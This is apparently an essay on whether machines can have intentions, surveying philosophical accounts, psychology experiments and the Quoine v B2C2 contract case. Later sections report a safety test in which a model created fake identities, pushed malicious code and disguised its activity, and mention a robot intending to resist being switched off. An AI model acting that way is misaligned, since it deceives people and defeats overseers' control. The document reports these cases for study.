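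Baker defends the third premise by arguing that a programmer could produce this perspective only if it resulted from applying explicit rules to separate pieces of information. She denies that the world people live in is a collection of independent facts that such rules could put in order. She also argues that no number of third-person facts about herself would force a person to conclude "that's me". Oedipus could learn the killer's height, his route and the day he travelled, and still wonder who the killer was. In her view, a computer has only third-person information, so it never comes to think of itself as "I".

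Baker concludes that computers cannot lie, because lying takes an intent to deceive. She also concludes that they cannot be malevolent, try to avoid mistakes or make promises. If she is right, a program that types "I'll remember that" has not made a promise.

### The caveman and the messy shopper

Berkich replies that there are less demanding accounts of intention. On Donald Davidson's account, a woman turns a dial with the intention of warming the room if she is in favour of warming it, believes that turning the dial will do so, and turns it because of this attitude and belief. The attitude and belief must also cause the action in the right way. In Davidson's example, Smith boards a plane marked "London" to fly to London, England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker quietly diverts it to England. Smith's attitude and belief made him board, but he reached his destination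 only by accident.

This account includes no thought containing "I". Berkich expects Baker to answer that the belief implicitly contains one, because the woman has to believe that *she* will warm the room. He distinguishes two readings of this. The woman may think "By turning this, I will warm the room", which takes self-consciousness. Or she may believe, of the person who is in fact herself, that this person will warm the room by turning the dial, which takes only some representation of herself. Berkich adds that Castañeda's requirement is too strict even for people. If a caveman called Thog had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger, the delay would probably get him killed.

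Thog the caveman is less of a problem for Castañeda than he seems, because Castañeda requires only a disposition to think "I shall climb this tree", and Thog can have that disposition when he is already halfway up.

Berkich's weaker reading of the belief also has a problem, because a belief that happens to be about oneself is not enough to act on. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) retells an example from the philosopher John Perry, who sees that someone in a shop is leaving a trail of sugar from a torn bag, and then realises that he is making the mess himself. Before he realises this, he may believe of the person with the torn bag that they would stop the mess by turning the bag over, and he may be strongly in favour of stopping it. But he won't turn his own bag over until he knows that it is the torn one.

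What Perry lacked could be simpler than self-consciousness, and Baker later came close to agreeing. Berkich reports that she distinguished a robust first-person perspective, which only persons have, from a rudimentary one, which infants and many animals have. In her example, a dog that wants a bone it buried earlier digs in the right place because it reasons from its own point of view, but it needs no concept of itself. Baker thought this was enough for a minimal sort of agency. By her later standards, then, the second premise of her 1981 argument was too strong, though it remains plausible that an agent has to represent the world from its own point of view.

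### A car with a notched disk

Berkich's other reply is about programming. He describes a clockwork toy car that came with a set of plastic disks. Notches in the edge of a disk moved a lever that turned the wheels, so each disk sent the car on a different route. In his view, Baker treats all programming as cutting notches, which would mean that a machine has no information except what its programmer supplies. He gives four counterexamples:

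- A machine with sensors is like a car with an echo-locator, whose disk notches itself to avoid obstacles.
- A machine that learns is like a car that adjusts its notches according to whether it is getting closer to its destination.
- A program that evolves is like a car that throws away the disks that get it stuck and uses the others as patterns for new ones.
- A program that writes programs is like a disk that produces more disks.

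For the last two, Berkich says, there is in a sense no programmer.

He is right about where such machines get their information, and Ashby made a similar argument about where they get their design. The point also helps answer the idea that a robot merely carries out somebody else's plans. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* discusses Wolf's example of an android, which it describes as only a vehicle for its programmer's plans. It replies that the example works only if the programmer sends the android new instructions from moment to moment, which is not what people ordinarily mean by programming.

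However, Baker objected to the kind of information a computer has, not just to its source. A robot's camera may record a rock that no programmer knew about, but "there is a rock three metres from vehicle number 2" is still third-person information. If no amount of such information can produce an "I", it doesn't matter that the robot collected it without help. So a machine's ability to learn, or to rewrite its own program, does not by itself overcome Baker's objection.

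A better answer is that a perspective need not be inferred from information. A visitor to a shopping centre could study a wall map without finding out where she is, and a more detailed map would not help. The map on her phone always has the phone at its centre, so "turn left" means left from where she is. Somebody arranged for the phone's position sensor to set the centre of the map, so the phone doesn't have to work it out from a longer list of shops. A robot that stores the rock as "three metres ahead" and steers accordingly has something like the dog's point of view. If acting requires only this rudimentary perspective, better organisation could provide it.

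A better algorithm would not provide consciousness of one's thoughts as one's own, and Berkich doesn't claim that it would. He thinks it would be daft at this point for a roboticist to say that there is something it is like to be her robot. But the fact that nobody knows how to program such consciousness doesn't show that it is impossible. Baker asserts that the robust perspective does not result from any rule-governed process. This claim needs a defence, because brain cells may follow rules as strictly as transistors do. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's remark that a person is an assemblage of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. List is writing about free will, but his point also applies to intention. If a person made of mindless parts can intend things, a computer's being made of mindless parts doesn't show that it has no intentions.

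### The man in the Chinese room

Searle's best-known argument is meant to apply to any program, however good. *AI/ML Chatbots' Souls, or Transformers* (Lazzari, 2024) gives a short version. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, and people outside pass him Chinese characters. He looks them up in a rulebook written in English that tells him which characters to send back. Suppose one message asks him to open the window, and the rules lead him to send out characters that mean "I'll do it straight away". The people outside think someone in the room intends to open the window, but the man has no idea what they asked or what he has agreed to do.

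Searle concludes that following rules for arranging symbols is not enough to understand what the symbols mean. If he is right, a better algorithm only gives the man a better rule book. His replies may come faster and fool more people, but he still doesn't understand them.

The main reply is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules and his scraps of paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. On this view, the man need not understand Chinese himself, just as a single brain cell need not understand English. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

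This answer isn't decisive. The man can tell us only that he doesn't understand, whereas the reply is that the system understands, and he operates it without knowing what it is about. Suppose the symbols give a sensible account of why the window should stay shut, while the man, asked in English, has no view about the window. There may then be more than one point of view to consult. Still, the reply shows only that the man's ignorance is poor evidence that the system doesn't understand, not that the system does.

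Lazzari puts more weight on a related argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who study how computers process language. They define meaning as the link between linguistic forms and what a speaker intends to communicate. Suppose a program trains on a large amount of English text and on photographs that nobody has labelled or connected with the text. It would have no way to pick out the photograph in which two dogs are jumping. For Bender and Koller, a program trained only on text likewise has no way to learn meaning.

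Unlike Searle's objection, this objection concerns something engineers can change. List cites Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who note that the most advanced systems can process images, sound and video and can be connected to robots. Such systems may still lack meaning, but not for the reason the photographs illustrate. This would not persuade Searle, because for him a camera only passes more symbols into the room. Using Bender and Koller's definition of meaning to show that machines have no intentions would also be circular, because the definition already makes meaning depend on a speaker's intent.

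### A heap of parts

Thomists have two further reasons for denying that machines can have intentions in the proper sense. They think a machine lacks both the unity of a living thing and the kind of intellect that willing requires.

Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, classes AI systems as sophisticated aggregates of parts. A bicycle is an aggregate because its wheel is the same sort of thing on the bicycle as on a shelf, whereas a leaf soon withers when separated from its tree. On this view, an aggregate has no nature that purposes could belong to. Tabaczek describes the way AI pursues goals as "teleonomy", a term that the biologist Ernst Mayr applied to behaviour directed by a program. Tabaczek considers the objection that an AI system might develop new dispositions amounting to rudimentary purposes of its own, but replies that these would still derive from purposes that engineers introduced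 and that the system would still be an aggregate.

The first half of this reply repeats the argument from origin, and Tabaczek gives no new reason to accept it. The point about aggregates is stronger because it concerns what the machine is, not where it came from. But it requires a way to tell an aggregate from a unity, and "teleonomy" doesn't supply one. Mayr used the word for living things, and Tabaczek quotes him as saying that behaviour based on an individual's genetic code is neither more nor less purposive than a programmed computer's.

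Lazzari mentions a test that might do better, from the philosopher Eleonore Stump. She argues that something has a new substantial form (the principle that makes it one thing of a certain kind) when it has new causal powers that are not just the sum of its parts' powers. By this test, whether a trained program is an aggregate would depend on what it can do. A sceptic can say that all a computer's powers come from its transistors, but would then have to explain why a swallow's powers don't come from its cells in the same way.

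The argument from intellect starts from language. Some modern Thomists think that anyone who says "the book is blue" shows a grasp of a universal, blueness, which is not tied to any particular piece of matter. They infer that the power that grasps it must be immaterial too. Since chatbots also produce such sentences, Lazzari considers whether they must have immaterial intellects. He answers that chatbots do not really attribute blueness to anything. For Aquinas, people get universals by abstracting them from things they have met, as when someone looks at a book and notices its colour. A chatbot only calculates which words are likely to come next.

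Lazzari also considers whether training could put concepts into a chatbot much as God, in Aquinas's view, gives angels their concepts directly, without experience. He rejects this because calculating how parts of the data go together is not the same as grasping a whole.

Lazzari argues only that what chatbots do gives us no good reason to think they have immaterial souls. The philosopher Gyula Klima, whom he quotes, argues more strongly that a computer's information can be universal only in a secondary sense that depends on human concepts, because the computer processes it in a material medium. If so, no algorithm could give a machine an intellect, or what Aquinas would count as intentions in the proper sense, since those require reason. The argument depends on the premise that universal concepts need an immaterial medium, which someone who thinks that brains produce them has no reason to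 accept.

Tabaczek, a Thomist, would still allow "machine prudence" in a system that uses data about the past and present to model the future, provided that people define the term carefully and don't confuse it with the human virtue. Aquinas similarly said that sheep intend their ends in a derived sense.

### Would it still have bothered?

Others define intention by its role in an agent's choices, whatever the agent is made of. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent were it also guaranteed to cause that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them.

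In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance is worth 10 to him, losing the garage costs him 3, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage then gives him 7 and doing nothing gives him 0. If doing nothing were guaranteed to bring him the insurance too, it would give him 10, which is better than 7, so he intended to get the money. If doing nothing were guaranteed to destroy the car, it would still give him 0, so he did not intend to destroy it. (Whether he is to blame for the car is another matter.)

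The formal version compares π, the agent's actual policy, with an alternative policy π̂. If E stands for the expected value and U for how good the result is for the agent, the main condition is

E(U under π) ≤ E(U under π̂, with the outcomes Y fixed as π would have made them).

Y must also be the smallest set of outcomes that makes this true, which prevents side effects from counting as intended. Alice may give to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and reduce her tax, and no single reason would have been enough. All three outcomes then belong in Y, but the newsletter she also starts to receive does not.

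Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill him in that way. The definition also counts necessary means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and work the machine, and if someone tries to switch it off first, it intends to prevent that, even if nobody gave it that goal.

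Researchers can seldom examine what a system believes, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test, in which they fix an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the test agrees with their original definition for an agent that always makes the best choice and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. The test implies that the agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun was not moving right to get it, because it carried on even when the coin was directly in front of it. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin.

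They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When told to make the user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit for breakfast. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user had mentioned an apple. In another version, GPT-4 had the information that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It prompted the user for "monkey" first, then for "banana".

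In one awkward case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that naming it shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Either way, the extra sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, which is a problem for any test that changes the situation by telling the system something.

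A thermostat is also a problem for the test. If the sun is certain to keep the room at 20 °C, the thermostat leaves the heater off, which looks like what Alice does with her watering can. This need not count as an intention under the formal version, which requires a change of policy, because the thermostat's rule for working the heater stays the same. But then GPT-4 may not pass either, because one fixed rule could make it hint until somebody mentions bananas and then stop. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far terms like "agent" and "policy" fit language models. They accept that their behavioural test covers a very broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

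### A rover and a rock

The accounts are easier to compare on a single case. Berkich describes how mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, while the rovers worked out their own routes by making maps and comparing the obstacles and slopes along possible paths. Suppose mission control sends a rover to a ledge thirty metres away, with a rock in between. The rover compares the two ways round and goes left because the ground on the right is steeper.

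Michael Bratman holds that intentions are commitments and not just desires. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that someone who has adopted a commitment filters later options through it instead of reconsidering everything at every moment. Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes Elizabeth Anscombe's view that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, where the answer gives the agent's reasons for acting.

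| Account | What it takes to go left with the intention of reaching the ledge | Does the rover do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Castañeda | Being disposed to think "I shall go left to reach the ledge" and endorse it | No, unless a stored route counts as such a thought |
| Davidson | Being in favour of reaching the ledge and believing that going left will do it, where both cause the movement in the right way | Perhaps, if its scores for routes count as attitudes and its map as beliefs |
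| Bratman | Being committed to the route, so that it guides later choices | It depends on how the software handles new information |
| Anscombe | Having reasons of one's own that answer "Why are you going left?" | Disputed, since "the right is steeper" explains the movement but may not be the rover's reason |
| Ward and colleagues | Finding another route just as good if it were also sure to reach the ledge | Yes, if the rover cares only about arriving safely |

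Bratman's account shows most clearly how a better algorithm could matter. One rover might compare both routes from scratch after every metre and happen to choose left each time. Another might adopt the left-hand route, stop considering the right and work out where to put its wheels next. The two would usually leave identical tracks. But if a slightly better path on the right came into view halfway round, the first rover would switch to it and the second would normally carry on.

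*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists further features of intentions on Bratman's account. An agent has to work out how to achieve what it intends, its intentions limit which others it can adopt, and it keeps track of whether its attempts succeed. It can also expect a side effect without intending it, as the rover could with its wheel tracks. Programmers can implement all of these features, and they have long built systems on Bratman's ideas. A critic may say that the second rover merely has an entry in its memory that the programmers call a commitment. Someone who defines intention by its role can answer that if the entry does everything a commitment does, the rover has a commitment.

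On Davidson's account, the answer depends on how broadly "attitude" and "belief" are defined. Berkich thinks the rovers come closer to fitting Davidson's account than Castañeda's, but he calls this intention of the crudest sort and admits that someone still has to show that a computer can have attitudes and beliefs. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses the terms more broadly. It takes a similar definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff and applies it to programs that learn from rewards without planning. The reward stands in for the desire, and the learned tendency to do what led to the reward stands in for the belief. The paper concedes that this definition of belief may be too broad, because such a program has no model of what its actions lead to. A rover with a map has a better claim to having beliefs. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) avoids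 the difficulty by measuring an "intention quotient", inspired by Bratman, that does not model beliefs or states of mind.

If the rover does intend to go left, nobody at mission control shares that intention, because they chose the ledge without ever having seen the rock. A machine could therefore have its own intentions about how to reach a goal that people set, much as a taxi driver chooses the route to a passenger's destination.

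### What recent systems add

Unlike the rover, a language model can answer "I'm going left because the right is steeper" when asked why it is going left. This answer seems to meet both Anscombe's requirement and Castañeda's, but a program that has learned from a vast amount of human writing would produce such sentences whether or not it had any reasons.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why it is hard to go further. We can usually guess an animal's motive, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, but nobody knows what drives to attribute to a language model, if any. A model that only converses also has no clear distinction between acting and talking, so when it contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement gives its real belief. The paper suggests studying models that write software or carry out other tasks, since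 their actions can conflict with what they say.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's choices can be predicted from the beliefs elicited from it. The paper suggests that concepts such as belief can help to explain and align these models' decisions. Its results are useful evidence against the view that a model's statements are unrelated to what it does. However, the tests used single decisions, and Bratman's commitments show up only over a series of them. The paper also accepts that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

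Some tests bear on Baker's first-person perspective. Ward's *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* reports that language models answered questions about themselves, such as when their training data ended, worse than people but better than chance. In another experiment, models trained to make risky decisions could describe this tendency, although the training data never mentioned it. Ward finds the evidence on self-awareness mixed, and knows of no test of whether a system can reflect on its own aims and change them. Baker could reply that these models have only third-person information about themselves, which they obtain in an unusual way. But the reply is less convincing when the information changes what the system does, as it did for the man with the sugar.

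The most striking behaviour comes from systems that act. Fourie describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. On Baker's 1981 view, none of this was lying or malicious. But it is hard to explain why the model invented people without saying that it did so to get the code approved. An experimenter could test that explanation by arranging approval in advance and seeing whether the model still created fake identities.

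Whether this amounts to intention depends on the theory. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which store their plans and goals as English sentences, have beliefs and desires on Fodor's theory, because English serves as their language of thought. They can also have beliefs and desires on theories that consider only dispositions to behave and reason, but may not on psychofunctionalism, which requires mental states to play the roles that psychologists find in humans. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that such systems have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. It discusses Grindrod's argument, based on Millikan's work, that a language model's words can be about things in the world, and points out that this would not show that the model intends them to be.

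Experiments can show which outcomes a system works towards, which it merely allows, how long it keeps to a plan and whether its stated beliefs predict its choices. For Ward and colleagues, and to a large extent for Bratman, little more is needed to show that it has intentions. But these experiments cannot answer Searle's objection that running a program is not enough for understanding, however well the program performs. They also cannot show that a machine meets Baker's original demand for consciousness of one's own thoughts, or Klima's demand for an immaterial intellect. A machine's failures do not support these objections either. A chatbot's foolish answer is no evidence for Searle's view, because he would also deny understanding to a chatbot that answered perfectly.

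Psychofunctionalists, by contrast, can consider how the machine works internally. If its planning worked very differently from a person's, they could deny that it had intentions even if it behaved perfectly. An engineer might then try to reorganise the machine.

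## How do observers and courts divide intention between machine and maker?

Psychologists can study how people talk about a machine's goals without first deciding what an intention is. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a silent film of about two and a half minutes. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described the shapes as living things, usually people, and told stories of pursuit, fighting and escape.

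Probably none of these students thought a triangle could be angry. The experiment shows how quickly certain movements make people think of words for intention. Those words were also the easiest way to report the film, since a chase is hard to describe using only positions and speeds. The experiment is therefore evidence that people find the words useful, not that they believe them. The film also had a real intention behind it, since somebody had arranged the shapes for every frame, but the students did not need to mention it.

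Serena Marchesi and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, tested whether people prefer mental or mechanical descriptions of a robot's behaviour. They showed 106 participants 34 short picture stories about iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, and asked them to move a slider between a mental and a mechanical description of each story. In a story about a card game, the mental description was that iCub was trying to cheat by looking at its opponent's cards, and the mechanical one was that it lost its balance for a moment. On a scale from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental), the average answer was about 41, so people leaned slightly towards the mechanical descriptions, though their answers were more mental for some stories.

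A slider of this kind measures which description people think fits the pictures better, so someone can prefer "cheating" without believing that iCub wanted to win. The test also did not offer the option of saying that a programmer had made iCub look at the cards.

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reviews work by Banks, who found that people attributed mental states equally to robots and humans when the two behaved alike. But when Banks asked directly whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60 per cent said no. Some people, then, seem to use mental terms for robots while rejecting what those terms appear to imply. Answers also depend on the kind of intention. In one of Kneer's studies, people ascribed an intention to deceive to robots as readily as to humans, whereas Mikalonytė and Kneer found that people were unwilling to ascribe artistic intentions to an AI system,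 even when they accepted that what it made could be art.

### The robot that used the wrong fertiliser

Stuart and Kneer wanted to know whether people mean such attributions literally. They recruited 614 Americans online and kept the 513 who passed an attention check and spent at least 15 seconds on the main task. Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "which can make its own decisions". Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season leaves many people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers.

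Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how far they agreed that Jarvis knew it would pollute the water and wanted to. The researchers did not ask about intention by name. Jarvis's knowledge affected the ratings far more than whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a company. Participants judged the action about equally wrong for all three. When Jarvis had the knowledge in the story, they agreed that the robot knew, just as they did for the employee and the company. Average agreement that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the water stayed below the midpoint for all three.

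The next screen offered four statements: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. If people credit a robot with knowledge only figuratively, they should prefer the more cautious wordings for the robot. Participants showed no significant sign of this, and Stuart and Kneer conclude that people literally attribute knowledge to robots.

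The experiment does not support a claim that strong. The story said outright that Jarvis knew, and a reader of a detective novel will agree that the butler knew about the will without believing that the butler exists. Participants also rated all four statements, so they never had to choose between them. The wording made little difference even for the human employee, which suggests that participants did not take the quotation marks to mean that the knowledge was not real. They also attributed knowledge to the company, though few people think that a company has a mind in addition to the minds of its staff.

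The results for blame hint at how people bring the maker into their judgments. When people in the story fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They also blamed it less than when the rain had prevented any harm, but this second difference was only just significant when the robot knew of the risk, and not significant when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once somebody has suffered, people look for a human who can be held responsible. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because participants were asked nothing about the robot's designers or the farming company.

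A robot's sophistication may distract people from its makers. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart (2021) found that people attributed more mental states and more blame to AI systems they considered more cognitively sophisticated. Other research suggests that the more people blame a system, the less they blame its owners, users and designers.

### Taking a chatbot's advice

Recent studies of language models deal more with minds in general than with intentions. In *From Tools to Thieves*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 metaphors for AI from a representative sample of Americans over a year. The metaphors became markedly more human-like during that time. Because participants were asked for metaphors, the results show which words they found fitting but cannot establish what they believed.

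In *The Influence of Mental State Attributions on Trust in Large Language Models* (2025), Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming asked 410 participants to rate a language model's capacity for consciousness and other mental states, and then to make decisions that they could revise on the model's advice. People who credited the model with more intelligence, which included reasoning and planning, took its advice more often. People who credited it with more experience, such as emotion, took it slightly less often. The intelligence ratings were therefore more than a manner of speaking, since they matched how people acted. But people can rely on a machine's ability to plan without thinking that it has intentions, as they can with a satnav that plans a route.

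*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, suggests that the impression of a mind is hard to shake off because fluent, responsive language triggers it even in people who know they are talking to a computer. The review proposes calling this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Grammar may add to the impression, because "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts the program where a speaker would normally go. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever observe that the impression soon fades with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' words into questions, but survives long conversations with current models. People can have the impression without believing it, much as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after one has measured them.

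### A puppet at the reception desk

In *Social Robots as Depictions of Social Agents* (2022), the psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer propose that people treat social robots as they treat puppets, statues and characters on stage. This would explain how people can talk to a robot as if it had intentions while knowing that it is a machine. A child at a Punch and Judy show sees a piece of cloth on somebody's hand, takes it as standing for a crocodile, and follows what the crocodile does in the story. If the jaw comes off, the child understands that the puppet has broken, not that the crocodile is hurt.

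A hotel guest could treat a robot receptionist in the same way. The robot is a plastic object with motors that depicts a receptionist, and the guest chats with the depicted receptionist. Like a human receptionist, the depicted one acts on somebody's behalf. If it quotes the wrong price, the guest will complain to the hotel, which may then complain to the manufacturer. The guest can therefore say that the receptionist "wanted to help" without attributing wants to the plastic or excusing the hotel.

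Commentators Bertram Malle and Xuan Zhao point out that the article sometimes claims that robots *are* depictions and sometimes that people *think of* them as depictions. Either claim could be true without the other. Kurt Gray and two colleagues reject the second claim, arguing that when people meet something that moves and talks, they interact with it as a real social agent with a mind. Banks's results suggest that many people can interact with a robot this way and still deny, when asked, that it has a mind. That fits the depiction theory fairly well, but it would also fit if people responded to the robot automatically and corrected themselves later, without ever thinking of it as a depiction.

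Another difficulty is that a robot waiter brings real water. Clark and Fischer could reply that an actor playing a waiter can also hand somebody a real glass. If nobody wrote the robot's lines in advance, as with a language model, they could point to improvised theatre. But the actor means to hand over the glass, the improviser decides what to say next, and a puppet has a puppeteer who decides what it does. The robot may have nobody in that role, since its engineers could be asleep or working for another company. The comparison therefore leaves open who, if anyone, intends what the robot does from moment to moment.

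The theory resembles the account on which a machine seeks a goal by analogy of attribution, because both allow people to speak truly of a machine's wants without giving it a mind. Under attribution, though, someone must really have the goal. A depicted goal need not be anybody's: the puppeteer has no wish to eat Punch's sausages. (Aristotle's *Categories* opens with a case like this, in which a man and a picture are both called "animal".)

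| | Whose goal is it, if the machine depicts an agent? | Whose goal is it by attribution? |
|---|---|---|
| The crocodile puppet is after the sausages | The crocodile's, in the story | Nobody's, so the account doesn't apply |
| The thermostat is trying to reach 20 °C | It depicts nobody, so the theory doesn't apply | The user's, or the designer's in a general way |
| The robot receptionist wants you to have a lovely stay | The depicted receptionist's | The hotel's, if it does want that |

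Depiction accounts for the last row, where the hotel's receptionist can be eager to please even if the hotel cares only about saving a night porter's wages. Under attribution, it would be false to call the receptionist eager to please unless somebody at head office cared about pleasing guests.

### Ten bitcoin for one ether

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose state of mind lay behind trades made by two computer programs rather than by people. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2, an English company, traded on it by computer. On 19 April 2017, B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin in 13 trades at about 10 bitcoin per ether, some 250 times the going rate of about 0.04. B2C2 gave up about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, and received about 3,092 bitcoin.

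Several things had to go wrong for this to happen.

1. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which accounted for around 98 per cent of the trades that kept the market supplied with offers. The program stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin.
2. Over the next six days, traders used up most of the orders that were left.
3. The exchange's software wrongly concluded that two customers could no longer cover the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.
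4. B2C2's program usually worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Without enough orders to go on, it fell back on 10 bitcoin, a figure that Maxime Boonen, the director who had written nearly all of it, had put in so that it would never be left without a number.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won, first at trial in 2019 and then on appeal. Quoine argued that its two customers had bought in the mistaken belief that they were paying close to the market price. In Singapore, a mistake about a fundamental term makes a contract void if the other party actually knew of it. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

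But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the morning. Two legal scholars, Low and Mik, pointed out that if only a trader's knowledge at the moment of contracting counted, a company that left everything to a computer could never lose on this ground. Quoine suggested imagining that the parties had met on a trading floor just before the deal. The majority called this wholly artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without meeting or taking a last look at the terms.

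The majority looked to the programmer instead. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, and the majority reasoned that such a program does only what its programmer made it do. They therefore asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would accept the price, and whether he was trying to profit from that. They also counted anything that he or whoever was running the program learned before the trades, because otherwise a trader could notice a fault and let the program keep exploiting it.

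On the evidence, Boonen had no such plan. He had lowered the fallback price from a very high number to 50 and then to 10, mainly to keep the program running and protect the company if something unexpected happened, and he thought trades at that price were unlikely. The trial judge found this opportunistic but not sinister, and the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed. The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

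The judges treated the program's offers as B2C2's own, without asking what the program knew or intended. Nobody at the company had these trades in mind, but it had agreed to be bound by whatever the program did within its limits. This was a general intention, like that of the thermostat's designer. B2C2 could intend to honour trades it had not foreseen, but it could not know about a mistake that nobody had yet made. The judges therefore attributed the deals to B2C2 without the knowledge that a human dealer would have had at the time, which might have undone them.

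One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented on this point. He thought any human would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Someone at B2C2 did see it at 6.15 the next morning, and sent Quoine a message about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought a court can consider how a party behaves once a mistake comes to light, and that it can be unconscionable to insist on keeping the gain. The majority replied that the message showed only what Boonen thought after the trades, and that a man who had set a trap was unlikely to have sent it.

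That reply is convincing about Boonen's motives, but Mance was mainly asking whether B2C2 could fairly keep the 3,092 bitcoin. His approach would make completed trades less secure, though the exchange's own terms called them irreversible. But it does not require a programmer to have foreseen anything.

### A price that nobody chose

At the trial in 2019 the judge, Simon Thorley, had compared such programs to a kitchen blender that saves a cook the work of mixing. He added that the law might have to develop differently for a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* takes up that problem by considering whose state of mind should count when a company contracts through a non-deterministic AI system with no human involved at the time.

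Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, would see little difference. He argues that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside, and that a chatbot's answers vary because developers decided to build in some randomness. That is a fair reason to hold developers answerable for the variation. But developers who build in randomness don't know which answer it will produce, and in a case like Quoine's the result depended on what somebody knew.

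Randomness may not be the difficulty. The Singapore Court of Appeal defined a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input, and then said that B2C2's program could not develop responses of its own. These are different properties. A trained network with fixed settings and no randomness is deterministic in the court's sense, even though nobody wrote its responses. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun could have been deterministic too.

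Suppose that B2C2 had trained a network on years of trading, and that it had learned to set a price of 10 bitcoin whenever the market went quiet, because high prices at such times had been profitable. The court could ask Boonen why he chose 10, but nobody would have chosen the network's price. A court might instead ask whether the trainer knew that the network was likely to exploit other people's mistakes. The majority's reasoning allows this, since it requires knowledge of the type of mistake, not its details. But a trainer who rewarded profit and never thought about mistakes would not have that knowledge. If he also had no reason to suspect the problem, the company would keep its profits, even if the network had become very good at exploiting people in trouble. Mance's approach would at least let a judge consider what the company did when it found out.

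### An app that errs on the side of caution

The philosopher Elena Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that courts and critics can find the responsible people by looking at a system's goals rather than at each step of its workings. She imagines an app that monitors a patient's mental health and has learned to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it. When the signs are unclear, the app overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the patient to seek help. This is sensible because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, a reason we could not find by examining the software's workings alone.

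Popa considers such an app an agent in a minimal sense. It can act without supervision, learn from the patient and set itself sub-goals, but its higher goals come from the people who designed and approved it. Because these human goals are part of what makes the app an agent, she doesn't treat it as a mere tool like a hammer, whose shape makes its use obvious. She takes the idea of minimal agency from Barandiaran and colleagues but uses it more loosely, since the app doesn't need to keep itself going.

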